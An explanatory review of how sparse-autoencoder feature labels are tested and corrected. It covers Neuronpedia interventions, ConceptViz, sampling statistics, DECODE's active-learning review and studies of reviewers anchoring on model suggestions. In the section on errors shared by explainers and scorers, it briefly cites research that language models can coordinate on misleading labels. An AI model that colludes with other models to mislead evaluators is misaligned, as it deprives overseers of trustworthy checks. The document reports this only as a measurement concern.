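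Users can test whether a name fits by intervening on the feature. They specify its layer, number and position in the prompt, along with a new activity level. The library then returns the model's changed output scores and the new activity of the other features. The other features' activity helps check the name, because changing a feature called "Texas" should affect the later features that supposedly depend on the state.

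*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows such a test with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The proposed explanation was that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with the idea of a capital to reach Austin. Suppressing the "capital" supernode made the model answer "Texas". Suppressing the "Texas" supernode made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York. When Lin instead added a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

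Lin considers these results strong evidence for the explanation, but not proof. Each group affected the part of the answer that its name suggests, which supports both names within this graph. However, the results do not show that every feature in the "Texas" group represents Texas, or that the group would play the same role in a prompt about Houston.

An annotated circuit's web address contains all the information about it, so the circuit is easy to share. Neuronpedia also lets users save and reload the smaller diagrams. But if two researchers start from the same link and rename different nodes, they end up with two versions, and the documentation doesn't describe a way to merge them or to send a new node name back to the dictionary. Transferring names automatically would be a bad idea because they can be misleading outside their graph.

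### Starting from a concept in ConceptViz

Neuronpedia's feature pages and circuit-tracer are most useful to someone who already has a feature or a prompt. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lets the user start with a concept instead. The user enters a word or phrase, and GPT-4o suggests clearer wording. The system compares the query with Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 2B, which cover a dictionary of 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers, and ranks the layers by their number of close matches. The user then picks a layer and explores a map that places features with similar labels near each other.

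ConceptViz ranks text samples for a selected feature by how strongly they activate it and by how similar they are in meaning to its label, then plots the samples by both rankings. If the label is good, the rankings should roughly agree. Samples that activate the feature strongly but differ in meaning from the label suggest that the label leaves something out, while samples that are close to the label but activate the feature weakly suggest that the label is too broad. The reviewer can go directly to these samples, which is faster than reading examples in order of activity.

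In one case, an expert examined a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics" and found that a sample using "plant" to mean a factory also activated it strongly. The expert tested more text containing the word, then steered the feature with a prompt about a garden. Increasing the feature's activity produced more botanical vocabulary, and suppressing it moved the text away from plants. Li and colleagues conclude that the feature mainly responds to the word "plant" but associates it with the botanical meaning. A corrected label could be "the word 'plant', including factories; promotes botanical words".

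The second case shows how a comparison can narrow a label. One feature was strongly active on superhero names. The user selected names such as "Superman" and "Batman" and asked for other features active on the same tokens. One of those features was also active on entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter, but not on Hercules or the Chinese folk hero Sun Wukong. A label limited to characters from entertainment franchises would fit these results better than one about heroes in general, though a few names are not enough to establish the exact boundary.

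Looking up features by the tokens they are active on also helps find relevant features whose labels are wrong. These can be hard to find with the initial search, which relies on existing labels.

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who had worked on language model research, three of whom had experience in explainability. After 20 minutes of training, each spent 20 minutes finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice. The ten questionnaire items averaged between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5, with 4.42 for testing a feature with text and 4.58 for steering it. One participant said steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything meaningful.

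These ratings show that the students liked the system and found it easy to use. The study did not compare ConceptViz with another tool or report how often participants reached the right conclusion about a feature, so it cannot show whether the system makes labels more accurate. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that all the participants already knew about SAEs and that the guided tasks may not reflect real research.

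### What happens to the old label

None of the three tools documents a complete way to manage corrections.

| | Neuronpedia feature pages | circuit-tracer, including its graphs on Neuronpedia | ConceptViz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person enter new wording? | Yes, as an additional label | Yes, for nodes and supernodes | No such function documented |
| History of changes to the wording | None documented | None documented | None documented |
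| Does the new wording reach a shared database of labels? | Yes, on the public site | No such function documented | No such function documented |
| Warning to people who used the old label | None documented | None documented | None documented |

Graph files have optional fields for the graph's creator, its creation time and the version of the software that generated it. These fields describe the graph as a whole. The format has no fields for a renamed node's previous name, who renamed it or why.

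Research teams therefore have to keep this information themselves. They can store the records in a shared, version-controlled file, keyed by each feature's full identifier, and link to the record in a comment on Neuronpedia. Before anyone reuses a saved graph or downloaded dictionary, a short program can compare its labels with the file and list those that reviewers have since corrected.

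## Reviewing a sample and extending the verdicts to every feature

At one minute per feature, a reviewer would need about 273 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work, to check every label in a dictionary of 16,384 features. A dictionary of 262,144 features would take about 4,370 hours, or more than two years. One minute allows only a quick look at the evidence, but experts can work at that pace. In the case study for DECODE, the review system that Kim and colleagues built, three experts averaged between 0.47 and 1.08 minutes per judgement, depending on the person and the task.

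Kim and colleagues paid the experts $70 an hour, or about $1.17 a minute. At that rate, spending one minute reviewing each of 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1.75 million. EleutherAI expected to label the same features for $1,300 to $8,500. Using a language-model agent for the review is not clearly cheaper than using experts, since Parkhamchuk and Payne report that their own labelling agent costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

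Reviewers therefore check a sample, and what they can conclude about the other labels depends on how they chose it.

### Estimating the error rate from a random sample

If every feature is equally likely to be selected, the share of wrong labels in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the dictionary. Suppose a reviewer spends five hours checking 300 random labels and finds no errors. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct labels would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and it would be smaller for any higher rate. The reviewer can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of n labels contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3/n. In a dictionary of 262,144 features, an error rate just under 1% would still mean about 2,600 wrong labels.

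Now suppose the reviewer checks 200 random labels and finds 30 errors. The estimate is 15%, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval around it:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.15, n is 200 and z is 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence. The centre is 15.7% and the half-width is 4.9 points, so the true rate is probably between about 11% and 21%. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is about 1,800 to 3,400 wrong labels.

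The size of the dictionary hardly affects the width of the interval, so 200 labels are about as informative for 262,144 features as for 16,384. But halving the width takes four times as many labels. For example, 120 errors in 800 labels would give an interval of about 13% to 18%.

Both calculations assume that the reviewer's verdicts are right. A reviewer who overlooks half of all errors could find none in 300 labels even when the true error rate is close to 2%.

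The result also depends on what the reviewer counts as an error. Parkhamchuk and Payne read the labels of the first 50 features in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and judged that 19 (38%, with an interval of about 26% to 52%) failed at least one of their criteria. Seven of these labels were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was mainly about the output, and three were unclear or too long. Only two were factually wrong, including one that described "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". If only factual errors count, the rate falls to 4%, with an interval of about 1% to 13%. The first 50 features are not a random sample, although a feature's number usually has little to do with the quality of its label.

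Published checks tend to use samples about this small. Bricken and colleagues scored only 162 features and neurons by hand, but their feature browser on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread can sort features at random, so readers can draw an unbiased sample. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged 150 random features from one language model and 192 from another, in random order and mostly without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. In *From Input to Output*, two researchers rated 40 features, which the team selected to cover different layers and low, middle and high scores. Even if a random sample of 40 contained no errors, the true error rate could still be about 7%.

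### Finding errors with a targeted sample

A reviewer can find more errors by checking suspicious labels, such as those with the lowest automatic scores, than by checking a random sample, in which most labels may be fine. If 120 of the 200 lowest-scoring labels in a dictionary are wrong and the overall error rate is 15%, the reviewer has found four times as many errors as a random sample of 200 would contain on average. But the 60% error rate applies only to those 200 labels, and the reviewer has learned almost nothing about how many of the rest are wrong.

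A targeted sample can make a dictionary look better or worse than it is. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) examines classifiers tested on selected examples and finds that the performance estimates can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Examples near the boundary between two categories are mostly ambiguous, and those far from it are mostly easy. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only the most strongly active features may see unusually good labels.

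The simplest remedy is to sample both random features and important ones, and report the results separately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested labels in each SAE for the 100 features whose removal did the most damage to the model and for 100 random active features. Readers can use the random group to estimate label quality across the dictionary, and the other group to estimate it for the features that matter most to the model.

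Reviewers can use the same sample both to find errors and to estimate their rate. *Active Testing* (2021) shows that picking the most useful items to check biases the estimate, but that the bias can be corrected if the items are chosen at random with known probabilities. Oikarinen and colleagues used this principle to weight images.

For example, a reviewer could divide a dictionary into the tenth of labels with the lowest scores and the other nine tenths, then check 100 random labels from each part. If 50 of the low-scoring labels and ten of the others are wrong, the raw error rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Weighting each part by its share of the dictionary gives the correct estimate:

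0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%

A simple random sample of 200 would have contained about 28 errors instead of 60, but its margin of error would have been slightly smaller, at about 4.8 points either way instead of 5.4.

### How DECODE reaches a verdict

Reviewing a sample leaves nearly all features without a verdict. DECODE trains a classifier on a reviewer's verdicts and uses it to assign verdicts, called extended verdicts, to features nobody inspected. Kim and colleagues applied DECODE to a dictionary of 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

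For each feature, DECODE collects 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity. It also collects three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama then scores every label by fuzzing and detection, and a smaller model gives each one an embedding score, for a total of nine scores per feature.

DECODE treats agreement among the explainers as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists do when several people independently code the same interview. It splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each phrase has a weight of 1 divided by the number of phrases in its label, so a wordy explainer counts no more than a terse one. With N explainers, the scores for a group of phrases k and for the whole feature are

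S_k = (E_k − 1) / (N − 1) × sum of the weights in group k

S = (1/N) × sum of S_k over all groups

E_k is the number of explainers that contributed to the group. Suppose the three labels for feature 4,117 are "postponed events", "events moved to a later date" and "sports fixtures". Each is one phrase with a weight of 1, and the first two form a group. That group's score is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) × 2 = 1. "Sports fixtures" comes from one explainer, so its score is 0. The feature's consensus score is (1 + 0)/3, or one third. It would be 1 if all three labels agreed and 0 if none did.

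High consensus can come from a shared mistake. Three explainers given only passages about drug doses might all produce the overly broad label "medical text". Kim and colleagues include the nine automatic scores partly for this reason, but those scores use random negatives, which often fail to reveal that a label is moderately too broad.

The reviewer works through three stages and can reach five final verdicts.

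| Verdict | Meaning | Stage | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 1 | Retrain the SAE |
| Well explained | The labels capture what the examples share | 2 or 3 | Keep the feature for later use |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 3 | Ask the explainer again, with a prompt about surface patterns |
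| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 3 | Ask the explainer again, with a prompt about context |
| Noisy activation | The examples share no coherent pattern | 3 | Retrain the SAE or set the feature aside |

In stage 1, experts compare features in pairs to find incoherent splitting. The software passes features that have no close neighbour and shows the examples for the remaining pairs side by side. One expert compared feature 13,143, which was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with feature 13,256, which was active only on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Both labels were accurate, but the boundary between the features was arbitrary, so the expert marked the pair as incoherent splitting.

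A random sample would rarely expose this fault. The experts' final totals for incoherent splitting ranged from 18 to 57 features, so a sample of 200 would contain fewer than one of them on average. Searching among features with similar directions is much more efficient.

In stage 2, the reviewer decides whether the labels are adequate. The software sends features with low average scores to stage 3. For the rest, the reviewer reads the activating examples, looks for a pattern, and compares it with the explainers' phrases and scores. Features with inadequate labels also go to stage 3, where the reviewer either decides what went wrong or overturns the earlier judgement and marks the feature as well explained.

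### Choosing which features to inspect

The classifier in each stage is a support vector machine, which separates categories with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. It retrains as the reviewer works. DECODE uses active learning, in which the software selects the cases whose verdicts should improve the classifier most, and it changes its selection method as verdicts accumulate.

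The software begins by sorting pairs or features into groups with similar statistics and offering the most typical member of each, 20 in each of the first two stages and 30 in the third. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) introduced this method, TypiClust, in *Active Learning on a Budget*. They argue that typical examples are best when a learner has few answers, and unusual ones when it has many.

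One of their examples shows why. Suppose 80% of cases are easy to learn and 20% are hard, and examples of hard cases are only a tenth as effective. With a examples from the easy part and b from the hard part, the total error is

error = 0.8 × e^(−a) + 0.2 × e^(−0.1b)

If the examples are initially split 80 to 20, shifting some to the easy part reduces the error when the total is below about 4.7, in the model's arbitrary units. Above that, the learner has mastered most of the easy cases and gains more from the hard ones.

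Once the reviewer has judged the typical cases, DECODE offers those nearest the classifier's boundary, where it is least certain. When new verdicts no longer change many predictions, the reviewer can turn to disagreements between classifiers. DECODE also trains a small neural network and a random forest, and lists cases where the main classifier is confident but the majority disagrees. This can catch confident mistakes that a search for uncertain cases would miss. The reviewer then sets a confidence threshold and lets the classifier assign the remaining verdicts.

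In Hacohen and colleagues' experiments, a classifier given the categories of only ten images, chosen by TypiClust, reached 93.2% accuracy on a standard collection with ten categories. TypiClust grouped the images using a model's representation of what they showed, whereas DECODE forms its groups from a few summary statistics, eight for each pair of features and 11 for each single feature, covering scores, activity and agreement between explainers. DECODE's classifier does not receive the labels or the examples as input, so it has little basis for distinguishing a label that misses a prefix from one that misses a topic if their scores are similar. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when different faults produce the same statistics.

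### Three experts and one dictionary

Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience tested the system separately. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent 127, 112 and 132 minutes making 138, 167 and 168 judgements, respectively. Some of these were intermediate, such as deciding that a feature's labels needed further diagnosis. The researchers therefore gave final verdicts by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features, or about 0.5% to 0.6% of the dictionary, and the classifiers assigned verdicts to the rest.

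The table gives each expert's final totals, with the number assigned by hand in brackets.

| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Missed syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |

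In each case, the system marked about half of the features as well explained. Most of the others were noisy, and explainer failures accounted for only 801, 1,430 and 1,410. Kim and colleagues conclude that the SAE caused most of the problems, so retraining it would help more than improving the explainers' prompts.

Extended verdicts can be fragile, as the totals for missed syntax show. Extending the verdicts to every feature turned Expert 1's three cases into 70 and Expert 2's six into 1,187. Both experts inspected the same dictionary, so the 17-fold difference cannot reflect a change in the real number of such features. Kim and colleagues recommend settling the boundaries between verdicts before extending them, for instance with a shared list of reference cases.

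The three totals for noisy features are much closer, but they are not independent, because all three depend on the same labels, scores and type of classifier. Kim and colleagues also chose the default threshold in stage 2 partly to balance adequate and inadequate labels, which may partly explain the roughly even split.

Across the three sessions, the experts themselves also recorded more verdicts of noisy features (61) than of explainer failures (20). But the software had selected those cases to train a classifier, so this ratio may not hold for the whole dictionary.

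A "noisy" verdict may not always mean that the SAE is at fault, either. An expert who spends a minute on 20 activating examples and sees no pattern will probably choose it, but a feature can show no pattern there and still be easy to describe by its effect on the output. Kim and colleagues suggest that such features may need a separate verdict. Retraining the SAE would not help if the feature is sound and the reviewer lacked the evidence to recognise it.

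"Well explained" has a similar weakness. The experts saw only activating examples, so they could not test whether a label was too broad. The automatic scores were their only evidence of this, and two of the three experts gave those scores little or no weight. Expert 3 asked for a way to enter new text and see whether the feature activated.

### How accurate the verdicts were

Kim and colleagues needed reference answers to assess the experts' verdicts. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 separately judged all 233 features that had received a final verdict from at least one expert. The author then read the model's reasons and settled on a final answer for each feature, without seeing the experts' verdicts. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature.

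The researchers measured agreement with these answers by macro-F1. Each of the five verdicts first gets its own F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each verdict, precision is the share of features given that verdict that have the same reference answer. Recall is the share of features with that reference answer that were given the verdict. If 20 features are marked as noisy, 15 of them correctly, and the reference answers contain 30 noisy features, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.6. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

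Without any reviewer, verdicts based on DECODE's default thresholds and the automatic scores reached 0.36. The table gives the results for each expert.

| Verdicts compared with the reference answers | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts from the session | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Only the expert's own verdicts | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Only extended verdicts | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

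A full session with one expert was barely better than the scores alone. The difference is too small to mean much, because the reference answer was "missed syntax" for only 16 of the 233 features and "missed context" for only 11. One more correct verdict among those 11 could raise macro-F1 by about 0.02.

The two approaches made very different mistakes, though. The automatic scores identified 84% of the well-explained features but only 10% of the noisy ones, and they marked 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The sessions with experts identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones. The expert sessions were the better choice for someone who wants to exclude unreliable features and is willing to lose some good ones.

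The experts' own verdicts agreed with the reference answers far more often than their extended verdicts did, although this comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. An expert's extended verdicts could be tested only on features that another expert had inspected, and the software had picked many of those because they were hard to classify. Extended verdicts may do better on ordinary features, but nobody has measured this.

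### The features nobody inspected

Pairs of experts reached a macro-F1 of 0.50 to 0.54, and all three together reached 0.62. Because of this improvement, Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts' judgements. For features that an expert had inspected, the researchers used the experts' own verdicts and settled conflicts by majority.

Most of the gain came from replacing extended verdicts with human ones, which changed a total of 259 verdicts across the three sessions, for a net gain of 158 correct ones. Majority voting could affect only the 33 features that two or three experts had inspected. It changed 21 verdicts, for a net gain of nine. The experts agreed moderately well, at 0.48 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones.

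The reference answers cover exactly the 233 features that at least one expert had inspected. The group therefore had a human verdict for every feature, and its score of 0.62 includes no extended verdicts. This is why the score is so close to the 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own verdicts. It measures how well people agreed with the author on the features they had read.

The other 16,151 features, or 98.6% of the dictionary, have only extended verdicts and no reference answers, so the group's score doesn't apply to them. The closest available evidence is the 0.23 to 0.29 measured for extended verdicts, but that comes from a sample chosen for other purposes. Kim and colleagues accept that the verdicts are unreliable for explaining what went wrong with an individual feature, but consider them good enough to identify the most common kind of failure.

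Choosing features actively was still a reasonable way to train the classifier. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows that the bias from active selection can even help when a neural network learns from little data. The bias becomes a problem when researchers use the same selected cases to measure accuracy. The same author, working at the same pace, could have judged another 200 random features in less than seven hours, which would have provided a fair test of the extended verdicts.

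### Judging before seeing the model's answer

The reference answers are also limited because the author read Claude's reasons before making a final decision. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much a model's suggestions can influence people. They gave crowdworkers 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination and asked them to tag each with themes such as mistrust or family influence. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

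GPT-4's tags had an average F1 of 0.47 against the tags of people who worked without suggestions, but 0.79 against those of people who saw GPT-4's tags first, although the model's tags were the same in both cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79. People also took longer with suggestions, between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

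Claude probably influenced DECODE's reference answers less than the suggestions influenced the crowdworkers. The author knew the subject well and made a separate judgement before reading Claude's reasons, while the crowdworkers saw suggestions from the start. The effect on the results is also harder to predict, because Kim and colleagues were not evaluating Claude. If the author moved towards Claude's view, the experts' scores could have gone up or down. Publishing the author's initial judgements would show how often the author changed them.

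Expert 2's session is a small example of the same influence. The expert usually read the explainers' phrases before the activating examples. For feature 10,361, the main phrase was "missing". The expert looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and decided that the labels were inadequate. In stage 3, the expert noticed that other examples expressed the idea in different words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well explained.

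In this case, reading the phrase first led the expert to take its wording too literally and reject a good label. The same expert reversed two other verdicts for similar reasons. The other two experts, who first formed their own idea from the examples, made no such reversals. Three cases from one person are weak evidence, but they fit Schroeder and colleagues' much larger experiment.

DECODE's interface does not require reviewers to look at the evidence before the label, and in stage 1 it displays a label above each feature's examples. Kim and colleagues suggest that future systems should enforce this order. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they write, already reveals the model's answer only after a person has made an initial judgement. Seeing the answer afterwards still sometimes helped people find cases they had overlooked.

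### Checking extended verdicts with a random sample

Expert 1 suggested that DECODE show reviewers a random sample of the verdicts it was about to extend. This would help estimate how often the extended verdicts are right, which the case study left open. Suppose someone plans to use only features marked as well explained. A reviewer could take 100 of them at random, excluding any that people had already inspected, and judge each one without seeing its extended verdict. If 80 really are well explained, the extended verdicts for this group are right about 80% of the time, with an interval of 71% to 87%. At one minute per feature, the check takes less than two hours.

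A random sample can also correct the totals. Simply counting extended verdicts treats the classifier's predictions as facts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) tested this shortcut on several real data sets, and in every case the resulting interval missed the true value. The paper's alternative uses a small set of human answers to correct for the errors in a large set of predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

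estimate = λ × (average prediction for unreviewed features) + average of (human verdict − λ × prediction) for reviewed features

To estimate how many features are noisy, a verdict or prediction counts as 1 for noisy and 0 for anything else. Suppose the classifier marks 45% of the unreviewed features as noisy. A reviewer judges 200 random features and finds that 70 of them, or 35%, are noisy, while the classifier marked 92 of the same 200, or 46%. With λ set to 0.5, the estimate is

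0.5 × 45% + (35% − 0.5 × 46%) = 34.5%

In a dictionary of 16,384, that is about 5,700 noisy features instead of the classifier's 7,400.

If the human verdicts are correct and the sample is random, this estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the classifier is systematically wrong. The classifier's predictions affect only the estimate's precision. If the reviewer and the classifier agreed on 60 of the noisy features, the margin of error would be about 5.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the 200 human verdicts alone. Without the classifier, the reviewer would need about 300 verdicts to get the same precision. If the classifier's predictions were no better than chance, the best λ would be 0, and the estimate would use only the human verdicts.

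The correction works for totals but cannot show which extended verdicts are wrong. If the classifier marks feature 4,117 as well explained, an auditor who wants to rely on that feature still has to inspect it.

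## Whether human review makes labels more accurate

An auditor who inspects feature 4,117 by hand assumes that a person's judgement will improve on the automatic label. The case for human review rests on four premises:

1. Explainers and scorers share errors, so automatic scores miss some wrong labels.
2. A person's errors are different from a model's.
3. A person with the right evidence is right more often than the explainer.
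4. The gain in accuracy is worth the reviewer's time.

If only the first two hold, a reviewer will notice some errors that a scorer misses but may also replace good labels with worse ones.

### Errors that explainers and scorers share

Some pipelines use the same model to write labels and to test them. In *MedSAE* (2025), Google's medical model MedGemma labels features from X-ray images, then tests each label by picking out the images that match it. If MedGemma mistakes a skin fold for a collapsed lung when labeling a feature, it may make the same mistake during the test, and the wrong label will score well.

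Two different models can also share errors. When Schroeder and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B tag conversation excerpts, the models' tags matched each other with an average F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.47 and 0.44 against the tags of unassisted people. Part of that gap comes from disagreement among the people, who found the tags hard to apply consistently. Kim and colleagues also cite research showing that language models can coordinate on misleading labels.

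A shared misreading raises a label's score only if it happens to fit the feature's recorded activity. The skin-fold label passes because the wrong name still picks out the right images. The label "animals" for a feature about cats, by contrast, passes because random test passages rarely mention other animals. A person who read only those passages would accept the label too, so that error is not a reason to use human review.

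When the model that wrote the labels also scores them, switching to a different scorer is an easy partial remedy. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on the text representations behind a medical search system. MedGemma wrote the labels and used them to predict which texts would activate each feature. Predictions from Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B also correlated positively with the features' actual activity. Gemma 3 is a weak check because Google built MedGemma on it, but Qwen comes from a different developer.

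A model can also find errors that another model made. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of 1,047 reference answers to medical calculation questions, some of which contained mistakes by GPT-4. Five copies of an auditing agent reviewed every answer, and 279 answers (26.6%) were flagged as suspicious by at least four copies. A physician checked seven of these and agreed with the agent each time. If only 80% of the agent's flags were correct, a sample of seven would all be correct about a fifth of the time. The check also did not measure how many errors the agent missed.

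The first premise is therefore more convincing when the same model, or a closely related one, writes and scores the labels than when the scorer comes from another model family.

### Whether people's errors stay different

People tend to adopt a suggestion once they have seen it. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations. Without suggestions, a majority of the five people who read each excerpt chose 40% of GPT-4's tags. When people saw GPT-4's tags first, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the tags came from an AI did not prevent this. All five people chose 8% of GPT-4's tags without suggestions, but 38% when the interface highlighted the tags in advance.

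GPT-4's suggestions also changed what people found in the data. Unassisted people found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's tags found it in 19. Those who saw suggestions generally felt more confident but did no better on simple comprehension questions. The tags were matters of interpretation, so the shift does not prove that the answers became worse, but it does mean that these reviewers were no longer an independent check on GPT-4.

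*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot, which found that people make fairly random errors when they work alone and more systematic ones when they correct suggestions. A second reviewer will often catch a random error but may well repeat a systematic one, so agreement between reviewers who have all read the same label is weak evidence that the label is right.

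Trained annotators may be harder to influence. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, studied five people marking semantic frames, the background situations that words bring to mind, such as a purchase. They marked some sentences from scratch and revised a model's output on others. They used a wider variety of frames when revising, though one would expect less variety if they had simply followed the model. However, wider variety does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, and each person worked on different sentences in the two conditions. Belcavello and colleagues also describe a 2009 study by Rehbein and colleagues, in which annotators made the same kinds of errors with and without suggestions.

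A model's answer can also help a person notice evidence they overlooked. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026), experts classified difficult laboratory tests from the same descriptions given to several models. They agreed with most of the models immediately in six cases, and in six more after reading the models' evidence. One expert had at first relied heavily on the tests' titles. These changes of mind could be corrections, or they could result from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

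The second premise is most likely to hold when reviewers write their own description before they read the label, as the reversed verdicts in Kim and colleagues' case study also suggest. A team can then measure how far reviewers move toward the label once they read it. *iSight* (2026) had eight pathologists each judge 200 tissue images before seeing a model's answers, then measured how often they changed an answer that differed from the model's. A team reviewing feature labels could include some deliberately wrong ones and count how many reviewers adopt them.

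### Human and machine labels compared

In an early comparison, OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons, labels from human contractors scored higher than GPT-4's, although both scored poorly. Half of the labels written by players of Neuronpedia's game also scored higher than GPT-4's.

People's advantage over models in labeling features had largely disappeared by 2024. EleutherAI compared one researcher's labels for 35 GPT-2 features with models' labels for 350 and found them similar. A later comparison by Paulo and colleagues, which used 100 human labels, found at most a small advantage for people.

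In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on the harder task of describing what groups of neurons do in an attribution graph. They used eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Given the same evidence, an expert and an automatic explainer each wrote two descriptions of every group, one covering the input tokens that drove the group's activity and the other covering the next tokens that the group made more or less likely. A simulator model then predicted these influences from each description, and the description was scored by how well the predictions correlated with the measured values.

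| Group | Inputs, person | Inputs, model | Outputs, person | Outputs, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

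The person's descriptions of inputs averaged 0.779 and the model's averaged 0.774, and each did better on four groups. For outputs, the person's descriptions averaged 0.648 and the model's averaged 0.812. The model did better on seven groups and tied on one. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model's descriptions of outputs were "vastly better".

The comparison was uneven, however. The explainer wrote 20 candidates for each description and the researchers kept the one that the simulator scored highest, but the person's description was not selected this way. If the scores of one explainer's candidates have a standard deviation of 0.09, the best of 20 will score about 0.17 above their average, as large as the whole gap on outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 also both wrote and simulated the output descriptions, so the explainer and simulator would have shared any habits of wording or interpretation.

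The results show that generating many candidates and selecting the best can match or beat one expert's attempt, but not that the model understood the groups better. The sample is also small, with eight groups described by one person.

These comparisons also leave the third premise largely untested, because it concerns a person with the right evidence, and the expert in *ADAG* had no more information than the explainer. A reviewer who steers a feature or tests close non-examples gains more information and could correct an error that rereading would not expose. To measure that benefit, researchers would need to score labels before and after review on passages the reviewer had not seen.

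*BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find differences between language models, reports that the researchers rewrote slightly inaccurate labels by hand. They discarded a feature if its label fitted fewer than ten of its examples and they could not correct the label. Labels corrected this way need retesting on new passages, as feature 4,117's label did.

### Whether a model can score a human label fairly

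A language model scored the human labels in all of these comparisons of human and machine labels. EleutherAI points out that people do not always write labels with fuzzing and detection in mind, and that labels people find good may need different measures. For example, the label "Rain checks and the like" might tell a person what feature 4,117 is about without making clear to a scorer whether a postponed court hearing counts. A low score for that reason would be fair if a model were going to use the label to sort passages, but less fair if the label were only meant to help people browse.

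Models also have known biases as judges. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists a preference for options that appear early and for longer, more detailed ones. A model asked to choose between a person's short label and an explainer's longer one could pick the longer one just for its length. Simulation and detection are less exposed to this, because the scorer only uses the label to make predictions, which are then checked against the feature's real activity. But the scorer must still be able to apply the label, and Schulz and Fallows found a scorer that could not recognise palindromes.

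People can also make the predictions. Bouchacourt and Brison gave five medical experts the automatic labels of 30 features, with one passage per feature, and asked how likely each feature was to be active on its passage. Half of the passages activated their feature. The experts' averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and all three errors were missed activations. The averaged answers had a correlation of 0.81 with the true answers.

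MedGemma's own correlation was only 0.44 on the medical texts used for training, but the two figures are not comparable because the experts saw only features drawn from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, and averaging five people's answers removes some individual mistakes. With 30 passages, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. The experiment shows that specialists can use the best automatic labels, but it did not test whether they can improve them.

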